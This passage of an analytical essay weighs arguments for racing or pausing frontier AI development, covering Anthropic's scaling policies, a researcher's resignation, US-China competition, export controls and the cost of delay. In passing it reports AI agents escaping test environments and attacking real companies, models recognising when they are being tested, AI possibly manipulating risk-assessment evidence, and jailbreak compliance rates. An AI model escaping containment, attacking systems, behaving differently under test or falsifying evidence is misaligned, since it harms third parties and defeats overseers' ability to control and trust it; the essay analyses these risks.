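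Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and a company cannot improve one without affecting the others. Spending longer on safety lowers *r*₂ but also reduces the company's chance of building the decisive system, while working faster raises that chance and increases the pressure on everyone else. Anthropic faced this choice early. After training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, it kept the model for safety research and released Claude only when the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. This restraint probably avoided some acceleration, but the public race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

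The gap between *r*₁ and *r*₂ also depends on how hard alignment is. In 2023 Anthropic described a range of possibilities. In its optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient, so even a fairly careless company would probably avoid catastrophe. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people, so a careful company would fail too. A careful company's direct advantage is greatest in between, when alignment is difficult but a serious effort can succeed. Anthropic wrote that if the pessimistic scenario is true, its role would be to provide evidence of the danger and "sound the alarm".

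According to one critic's reconstruction, summarised in the forum post *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent*, Anthropic assumes that aligning superhuman AI is probably not that hard and that misuse by totalitarian regimes or rogue actors is reasonably likely. Those assumptions would make an early lead look valuable. But in its 2023 essay, Anthropic said alignment could plausibly be anything from very easy to impossible.

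The condition assumes that a single system decides the outcome. If several companies' systems could each cause a catastrophe, a careful newcomer adds its own risk to the existing ones. If two rivals each have an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 36%. A third company with a risk of only 10% raises the total to about 42%, unless it makes the others safer. Amodei hopes a careful company would do that, partly because carefully built AI may be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

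### What rivals copied

The best evidence for a race to the top comes from *responsible scaling policies*, in which a developer promises stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its policy that September. It defined AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level described what a model could do and the precautions the company would need before training or releasing it.

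In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) assessed how well this had worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Some companies had also copied its use of *classifiers*, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block material that could help someone make a biological weapon. California, New York and the European Union then began requiring developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* likewise describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for these rules.

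Anthropic was assessing its own influence, but the order of events fits its account. It is harder to know how much would have happened without a careful company at the frontier. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic credited the basic idea to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, an outside testing group that later became METR, and said it had also drawn on government proposals. Those groups might have persuaded other developers directly, though a working company's example probably helped.

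Rivals copied some practices more readily than others. A framework is easy to publish, especially if the company can rewrite it later. Classifiers are stronger evidence because they take computing power to run and sometimes block legitimate users. Amodei's recruitment story would be more convincing if he named the practices that spread this way, but he refers to them only as "X".

Anthropic also admitted that part of its plan had failed. It had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. A longer trial in a real laboratory, which Anthropic supported, was also inconclusive. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available.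 The company found that federal policy had meanwhile moved towards competitiveness and economic growth.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the required safety procedures. A footnote said that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", the company would not lower a model's safety level just because other companies' models were equally dangerous. The 2024 version repeated the promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

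Anthropic activated the policy's third level of safeguards in May 2025, and credits the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers. But by then it had begun to relax some of the policy's terms. In March 2025 it dropped a 2023 promise to define tests for each level before training models at the level below, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat steps. In May it also narrowed the security standard for the third level, a revision that Anthropic (2026) describes as minor. The safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

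Anthropic made the larger change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer promises that Anthropic will meet the industry standard alone. The company said that catastrophic risk depends on several developers, and that if it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

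The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in two cases:

- It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument of its own. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary.

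Neither case covers a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners would be greatest. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause in other circumstances. According to the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when neither commitment applies. That leaves the decision to the company's judgement at the time.

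Anthropic had a serious practical reason for the change, because some of the safeguards it had imagined for later levels may be impossible for any single company to put in place. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Taken literally, the old promise might have required Anthropic to stop for years. The company could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said publicly that it had chosen not to.

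But the promise was valuable largely because it would still apply when it became hard to keep. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic had known in 2023 that it would have competitors, and had ruled out using their dangerous models to justify its own. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. In a follow-up, he added that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

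Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, goes further in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, where she accuses Anthropic of dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. She thinks the company's policies had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots already do.

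The new policy is stricter in some ways. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review it in certain circumstances. At least 200 employees must see the complete version. These measures make it easier for other people to notice a danger, but they do not require the company to stop if someone finds one.

In the entry condition's terms, Anthropic gave up a strong guarantee about *r*₂ to protect *w*, its chance of building the decisive system. This could be the right choice if its models remain much safer than its rivals' would be. If competition gradually lowers its safeguards to its rivals' level, then *r*₂ equals *r*₁ and its entry has no direct benefit, however likely it is to win. Its example could also weaken rivals' safeguards, since a rival that copied Anthropic's promise to pause can now copy its reasons for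 abandoning that promise.

### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He had worked on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, for about three years, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly." According to Nolan, Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to behave as responsibly as they would.

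Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though he still had a stake in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected it would have to, because a company under pressure to race will "skip steps in the oversight process". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped staff justify pressing ahead. His account is weak evidence of past misconduct, but it supports the worry that a careful company will become less careful as the race gets closer.

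Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Newport quotes his post in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that it still lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to produce one. He was talking about future systems and stressed that the risk from current models was low. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have no reliable way to align AI, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

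The evidence from current models is mixed. According to Nolan, executives at both companies have argued that more powerful models usually follow their users' intentions better, but that the consequences can be worse when they don't. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who doubts that today's kind of AI agent can become superintelligent, notes that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records from its coding agents and found no high-severity incidents. But the agents that escaped from test environments attacked real companies without anyone asking them to.

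Newport thinks the danger comes mainly from agents that have hacking tools, few safety checks and days to work unsupervised. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing them with almost no effect on revenue. He may underestimate the lost revenue, since the ability to work alone for days also makes agents useful for large software projects. But if he is even partly right, a careful developer could give up some of its most dangerous work and stay in business.

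Good behaviour in everyday coding is also limited evidence of how a superintelligent system would behave. In 2023 Anthropic compared the problem to chess, where a beginner cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Tests may become less informative too. Coxon told Axios that models now routinely detect when researchers are testing them and reason about it.

Both companies hope more capable AI will help work out how to align its successors. Hubinger does not consider this a plan yet. The difficulty is that people would have to trust the AI doing the research. Anthropic warns in its 2026 policy that AI systems may eventually do much of the work behind its risk assessments, and that people would then have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence.

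In reply to Coxon, an Anthropic spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy, and supported a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace the release of powerful models. It had also recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", as Huamani (2026) reports in *'Gambling with our lives'*. These replies concern how careful Anthropic is relative to its competitors. They do not answer Hubinger's point, because a company can have the best safeguards in the industry and still not know how to align superintelligence.

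The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* treats the two men's choices as opposite answers to the same dilemma. Coxon decided that the fear of a worse competitor did not justify continuing to work on the technology, and Hubinger decided that it did. Their jobs may partly explain the difference. The company loses some of its ability to make models more powerful when a pretraining researcher leaves, but if an alignment researcher leaves, it does less safety work while models keep getting more powerful at much the same speed. Someone who thinks the company should not exist could therefore still have a good reason to do alignment research there.

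Staying also gives researchers information and authority. Hubinger's warning carried weight because he runs the work he was describing, and he could publish it without resigning. Anthropic's policy bars the company from imposing contract terms that discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. Researchers who stay can also argue for more computing power for safety work or object to a release, which a less worried replacement might not do.

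This defence has limits, because alignment researchers make a company's models more useful as well as slowing the company down or making it safer, and their presence reassures customers, recruits and legislators. If Anthropic relies on that trust to move faster, Hubinger's team contributes to its speed as well as its safety. Whether he does more good by staying depends on whether the company would change course on his advice.

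Anthropic has described two standards for deciding whether to keep building AI. In 2023 it wrote that it should always act as though alignment might be essentially unsolvable, unless it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The 2023 standard requires evidence of safety before the company relaxes, but Amodei's lets it continue until it has evidence of danger. A company with no plan yet for aligning superintelligence could fail the first standard and still meet the second.

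## "A rival state would win the race"

Most of the companies Anthropic hopes to influence are American, and Congress could bind all of them with one law. It could not bind a company in Beijing. Many people who would otherwise accept a slowdown therefore reject it because of China. Their argument has four premises:

1. China is racing to build the same systems.
2. China would not stop if the United States did.
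3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the extra danger of going fast.
4. Going fast is the way to prevent a Chinese lead.

"We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, according to Axios. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, co-signed the introduction to that year's White House AI Action Plan, which describes a race for global dominance. While the White House was preparing the plan, OpenAI told it in a written submission that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. The company cited this when asking for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train models on copyrighted work. OpenAI would have benefited from both even if China had no AI industry, though that does not make the warning false.

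Anthropic accepts the first three premises but has doubts about the fourth. Its policy paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), warns that a neck-and-neck race would push firms to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. The company wants the United States to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, mainly by denying Chinese laboratories chips and access to American models.

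### What China is building

Chinese companies are trying to build frontier models, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI. Anthropic notes that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories and highly talented staff pursuing such models, and that the Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips.

The Chinese government's aims are harder to establish. Its main programme, AI+, aims to put AI into factories, public services and consumer devices. The cabinet's August 2025 plan targets more than 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030, but does not set a goal of building superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of China's leaders pursuing superintelligence in the winner-takes-all way assumed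 in American talk of a race.

According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with few or no military links. Anthropic replies that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI and has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Both could be right, since an army can use a model built without a military purpose, especially if it is *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run it.

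If China mainly wants wide use of AI, a more powerful American model may not win the contest, and the United States would gain more from helping its hospitals and manufacturers adopt AI than from cutting months off safety testing. Anthropic itself warns that China could make up for slightly weaker models by putting them to work faster. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that America's strategy of building frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. But the chips and engineers that help spread AI can also help build superintelligence, and China's leaders might change their plans if they thought the United States was close to building it. Premise 1 is therefore true of several Chinese companies but unproven for the Chinese state.

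### Would Beijing stop?

Chinese official publications now describe loss of control in terms close to Amodei's. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan argues that no country can manage such risks alone.

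The journal's website had covered the subject in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), wrote that a long-held fear had finally come true, and blamed America's market-led policy for paying too little attention to safety. Zhong called on leading companies to develop AI prudently and fit their models with guardrails, but insisted that refusing to develop or use the technology was never the answer.

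Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Building a fair and reasonable global AI governance system together") proposes remedies including safety red lines and keeping AI under human control at all times. It recommends that countries build trust by cooperating first in less sensitive fields, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, but does not list loss of control among them. China also plans to speed up AI legislation, which could let the government make its own companies delay a dangerous model.

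None of this is an offer to pause. A country that is behind can gain from warnings that slow down the country ahead, so the essays are weak evidence of what Beijing would do. They do show that the party is willing to tell its own officials that the danger is real. Better evidence would be a sacrifice, such as Chinese regulators holding back a domestic company's best model.

Bessent is probably right that China would not copy a unilateral American pause, but it might accept a joint slowdown that each side could check. Amodei was sceptical in an early 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk. He understood that an American delegation had found little Chinese interest in AI safety, and he thought only truly compelling evidence of danger might persuade both powers to hold back. The Hugging Face incident has since provided some such evidence. But *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz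 and Metz, 2026) reported low expectations of any serious AI accord before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026.

### How far ahead the United States is

Western experts generally put the American lead at around six months, according to Volz and Metz. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months on its capabilities index since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

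The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimates when American AI models had the same capability as a new Chinese one. It uses item response theory, a method from school examinations, with each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The probability that a model with capability θ (theta) solves a task of difficulty δ (delta) depends only on θ − δ, and is 50% when the two are equal. CAISI runs many models on many tasks, finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, and then compares the Chinese model's θ with those of the American models.

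CAISI (2026) used this method and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own published scores implied a gap of only two months. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model almost matched the leading American one on competition mathematics, where both scored close to 100%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Private tests are usually more trustworthy because developers can tune a model for public ones, deliberately or not.

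The size of the gap also depends on the skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was six months behind American models overall but only four months behind on hacking. A month later, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said had "all but erased" the American lead. Kimi had beaten the top American models in tests of front-end coding, the part of programming that deals with what users see, but it then trailed them in hacking tests run by the British and American governments. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tests of attacking browser software, it never gained full control of the target,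 while the American models did so about 20 times.

Part of the disagreement comes from how analysts measure the gap. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that companies release models in jumps, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, its successor scores 120 in July, and a Chinese model scores 110 in October. The Chinese model is nine months behind if an analyst compares it with the January model, three months behind if they compare it with the July model, and six months behind if they assume American scores rose in a straight line between the two.

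Differences in scores can also mislead. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a 2.7% gap between the two countries' top models, a figure from Stanford University's annual AI Index. A gap that small can still take months to close, particularly on tests where every good model scores near the maximum.

These estimates mostly compare publicly available models. In September 2026 OpenAI had an unreleased model more capable than its best public one, so the real American lead may be longer, though Chinese companies may also be holding models back. Six to eight months is a reasonable estimate for public models, but it would be risky to base national policy on a lead of exactly seven months.

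### When a Chinese lead would be the greater danger

In support of premise 3, Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always depended on human enforcers to watch and punish everyone else, that some enforcers refuse or change sides, and that powerful AI could do the enforcers' work. It cites China's surveillance of ethnic minorities in Xinjiang as an early example. Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. The company argues that if a Chinese company had been first to build a similar model, the Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one.

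Safety is another reason. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When a common trick for getting around safeguards was used, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. GLM-5.2 resisted such tricks better than the DeepSeek model, but CAISI found that it still answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did.

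These are good reasons to prefer an American lead, but premise 3 needs more than a preference. Suppose that going fast lowers the chance of a Chinese lead by *g* and raises the chance of an AI catastrophe by *r*, and that a Chinese lead would be *b* times as bad as the catastrophe. Speed is worthwhile only if

*gb* > *r*.

If going fast makes a Chinese lead 30 percentage points less likely and a catastrophe 5 points more likely, it is justified only when a Chinese lead would be at least one-sixth as bad as the catastrophe. If it makes a Chinese lead only 10 points less likely, with the same added risk of catastrophe, the lead would have to be at least half as bad.

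People who fear a permanent worldwide dictatorship may accept either figure, but those who compare human extinction with a government that people might outlive or reform will probably reject both. Bessent's remark leaves out *r*, as if building AI first would still benefit a country that had lost control of it. He also seems to assume that whichever country pulls ahead stays ahead. Anthropic thinks the word "race" can falsely suggest a finish line, and expects a continuing contest in which falling behind for a few months would be serious but not necessarily final.

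The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to Amodei, points out that a catastrophic failure to control AI would harm countries both inside and outside such a coalition. The danger of building AI quickly would therefore fall on people in every country, most of whom have no vote in the United States or China.

### Spending the lead

A country that leads in AI can use some of its lead to work on safety. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead of its rival, it might use six months of that time to make sure its systems were safe and still stay in front. If the two countries were level, he said, they would face a "very bad dilemma" because neither could wait without risking falling behind.

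If a country is *L* months ahead and stops advancing for *C* months, its lead shrinks to *L* − *C* months, provided its rival carries on at the same speed as before. It can stop for up to *L* months before the rival overtakes it. Epoch AI puts the average lead at seven months, so a three-month pause would leave four. Slowing down uses up less of the lead than stopping for the same period, so a year at half speed would use six months.

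Several things could change the size of this budget:

| Situation | After a six-month American pause | Longest pause before China draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month lead, China at full speed | US ahead by 1 month | 7 months |
| The true lead is only four months | China ahead by 2 months | 4 months |
| Chip controls cut China's speed by a quarter | US ahead by 2.5 months | 9.3 months |
| Chip controls have already lengthened the lead to 18 months | US ahead by 12 months | 18 months |
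| China agrees to go at half speed | US ahead by 4 months | 14 months |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. That lead is only seven months, so the United States can slow down that much and stay ahead only if China slows down too or chip controls hold it back. This makes global coordination, the third and hardest step of his plan, more important than its place in the order suggests.

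Copying also affects how much a rival gains from a pause. In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this to American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Suppose a rival needs seven months to copy whatever the leader releases. If the leader stops, the rival still catches up after seven months, because it can go on copying models that already exist. After that it has to rely on its own research. If that research advances at a quarter of the usual speed, a ten-month pause leaves the rival less than one month ahead, instead of the three months it would lead by at the usual speed.

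Copying also weakens premise 4. A leader that goes faster gives its rivals better models to copy, and if copying still takes seven months, the lead stays at seven months. The gap in capability may grow, but the leader gains no extra time for safety. Keeping models private would help more than going faster. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi did so poorly at hacking, which would make sense because American companies block much of that work in the public versions of their models.

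The case for spending the lead on precautions is strongest if an uncontrolled system would harm the winner too. If a rushed superintelligence had a 20% chance of escaping control, and each month of precautions lowered that chance by 2 percentage points, an American developer with a seven-month lead could spend six months on precautions, cut the risk to 8% and still finish first. Taking no precautions would widen its margin of victory but leave the risk at 20%. If it spent nine months and China took no precautions, China would finish first and the world would still face the 20% risk. On these invented figures, the best policy is to spend nearly all of the lead, and to go further only if China also slows down. Since nobody knows the true lead, a sensible government would keep some months in reserve.

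American AI companies can use their country's lead over China to slow down only if they do so together. An Anthropic model and an OpenAI model shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, with Google close behind (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A company that paused for six months would probably lose its place to another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. OpenAI did pause parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident, but companies that cite China have more often treated the lead as a reason to keep going than as a chance to slow down.

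### Chip controls as an alternative to speed

Amodei told ChinaTalk that the two ways to stay ahead are to accelerate or to hold back the adversary. Holding China back creates time for caution that acceleration would use up. The main way to hold it back is export controls, which bar companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The United States introduced sweeping controls in October 2022. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to these chips and tools was the most significant controllable factor that could allow China to catch up.

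The figures suggest that export controls can have a large effect. According to one analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at Chinese laboratories have complained that a chip shortage holds them back. By November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

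The export controls have gaps, however. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, because the law restricts sales but not remote use. Anthropic wants Congress and the administration to close both gaps.

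Nvidia argues that if it cannot sell chips to China, Huawei will gain the customers and experience to catch up. Sacks used similar reasoning in 2025 to defend sales of less powerful chips. Amodei concedes that China will probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but he expects the decisive period for AI to come by 2030. His reply is convincing only if his forecast for AI is roughly correct. If powerful AI takes until 2040, export controls may have helped create a stronger competitor.

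The Cairo Review makes a wider case against the controls. It puts their cost to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and notes that China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals. It also warns of a risk to Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips that American companies use. If Beijing thought those chips were about to give the United States a decisive advantage, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not.

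Export controls also damage trust. In an essay, Qing Yuan blames repeated rounds of controls by "individual countries" for undermining cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Chinese officials would probably say this whether or not it was true, since they want the chips. But a policy that lengthens the American lead while making a joint slowdown less likely could leave less time for safety overall. In the table above, persuading China to go at half speed allows a pause nearly five months longer than cutting its speed by a quarter.

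Anthropic benefits commercially from keeping Chinese competitors short of chips and stopping them from copying Claude. But in September 2025 it gave up some customers by barring companies with majority owners in China, wherever they operate, which is at least consistent with its stated reason.

### A race that defeats its own purpose

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to run it. The race makes sense only if the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. But a rival that believed this would have a strong motive to sabotage or attack the leading country before it finished. A system powerful enough to overwhelm a major military would also be very hard for its makers to control. Even if they did control it, the few people in charge could overpower their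 own country's democratic institutions as easily as they could a foreign enemy.

Part of this argument is weaker if AI brings a large advantage but not a decisive one. A lead would still be worth having, and a rival would have less reason to start a war over it. But falling behind would also be less disastrous, so there would be less reason to accept extra danger to stay ahead.

Katzke and Futerman think the two countries face a *trust dilemma*. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back if it could be confident that the other would too. Suppose a country values the outcomes like this:

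| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country holds back | 4 | 1 |
| The country races | 3 | 2 |

If the chance that the rival will hold back is *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is more than one half. Bessent in effect puts *p* at zero, which makes racing the right choice even for a country that would much prefer a joint slowdown.

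What leaders say can change *p*. Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could help to start one, because each side hears the other's speeches and prepares for the worst. In 2017, according to the Cairo Review, Amodei warned that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2025 he answered, reasonably, that the two governments would compete by default whatever he said. But an American official who announces that China will never pause still gives the Chinese government a reason not to pause.

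Verification could raise *p* without requiring either government to take the other's word. Frontier training needs huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could count chips and monitor large data centres. Smuggled chips would be much harder to detect, as would software improvements that let a developer do more with fewer chips. Since a seven-month lead is short, even modest cheating could matter. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and start preparing verification measures now, before either country has agreed to slow down.

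Anthropic believes that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead, because the lead would give it more to bargain with. Nuclear arms control gives some reason to doubt this. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons in 1972, when the Soviet arsenal had roughly caught up. A government far behind may suspect that any agreement would make its inferiority permanent, while one far ahead may see little need to sign.

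## "The benefits are too great to delay"

Company leaders also give a more hopeful reason for speed than competition with China, and it would apply even to a developer with no rivals. They argue that advanced AI could cure diseases and make the world much richer, so people will die for every year it is delayed. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that AGI could increase abundance and speed up scientific discovery. Because the upside was so great, he thought it neither possible nor desirable for society to stop developing it forever. Hassabis told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in 2025 that AI might help to end disease within about a decade.

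### A century of medicine in a decade

The fullest version of the case is Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines AI that amounts to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He argues that it would not transform medicine overnight, because cells take days to grow, animal experiments months and human trials years. But he estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of them, and could often have made them sooner. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Amodei concludes that biology is mainly short of talent. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting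 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

Amodei argues that clinical trials, the obvious bottleneck, are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. His argument is weaker for ageing and slow diseases such as Alzheimer's, where it may take years to show that even an excellent drug works. He hopes that better animal models and simulations will shorten those trials.

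The five to ten years in Amodei's earlier prediction begin when powerful AI exists, which he thought could be as early as 2026, so the lack of a cure for cancer in late 2026 does not prove him wrong. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, or by 2031 to 2036. He added that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

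So far, AI's best-known contribution to medicine is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold speeds up an early step in drug research, but patients benefit only after all the later steps. Some drugs that AI helped to design have reached trials. In 2025 Insilico Medicine reported that one had improved lung capacity at its highest dose in a 12-week trial, but the trial had only 71 patients, too few to establish that the drug works. By late 2026 AI had advanced fastest in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer within minutes. This is what we would expect from the limits Amodei himself describes, which also suggest that cures will arrive well after the models that make them possible.

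The economic benefits may lag too. The economist Charles Jones compares the economy to a chain with *weak links*, tasks that hold back everything else until they are automated. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so even an unlimited supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer if other tasks stayed slow. Jones expects AI to add only modestly to growth for at least a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). In his model with Christopher Tonetti, summarised by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, explosive growth is possible but takes 75 years to arrive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) warns that weak links may delay the benefits but bring the dangers forward, because someone who uses AI to break a single link, such as the financial system, could do great harm.

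### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8.2 billion. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a share *q* of those deaths. Getting it a year later then costs 60*q* million lives. If safety researchers use the year to lower the chance of everyone dying by *x*, they save 8.2 billion × *x* lives on average. The two are equal when

*x* = 60*q* million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7% × *q*.

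If AI would prevent every death, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile for people now alive as long as it cuts the chance of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points or more. Someone who puts that chance at 10%, as Hubinger roughly does, should accept the delay if it removes a fourteenth of the risk, while someone who puts it at 1% should accept it only if it removes nearly three-quarters.

The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change:

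| What counts | Cost of a year's delay | Cost of extinction | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of people now alive, *q* = 1 | 60 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.73 points |
| The same, *q* = 0.5 | 30 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.37 points |
| The same, *q* = 0.1 | 6 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.07 points |
| Years of life, if AI gives 10 more years to each person it saves and an average person has 40 left | 600 million years | 328 billion years | 0.18 points |
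| Years of life, if AI gives everyone 1,400 more years | 84 billion years | 11.5 trillion years | 0.73 points |
| Lives, *q* = 1, counting 100 billion future people | 60 million lives | 108.2 billion lives | 0.06 points |

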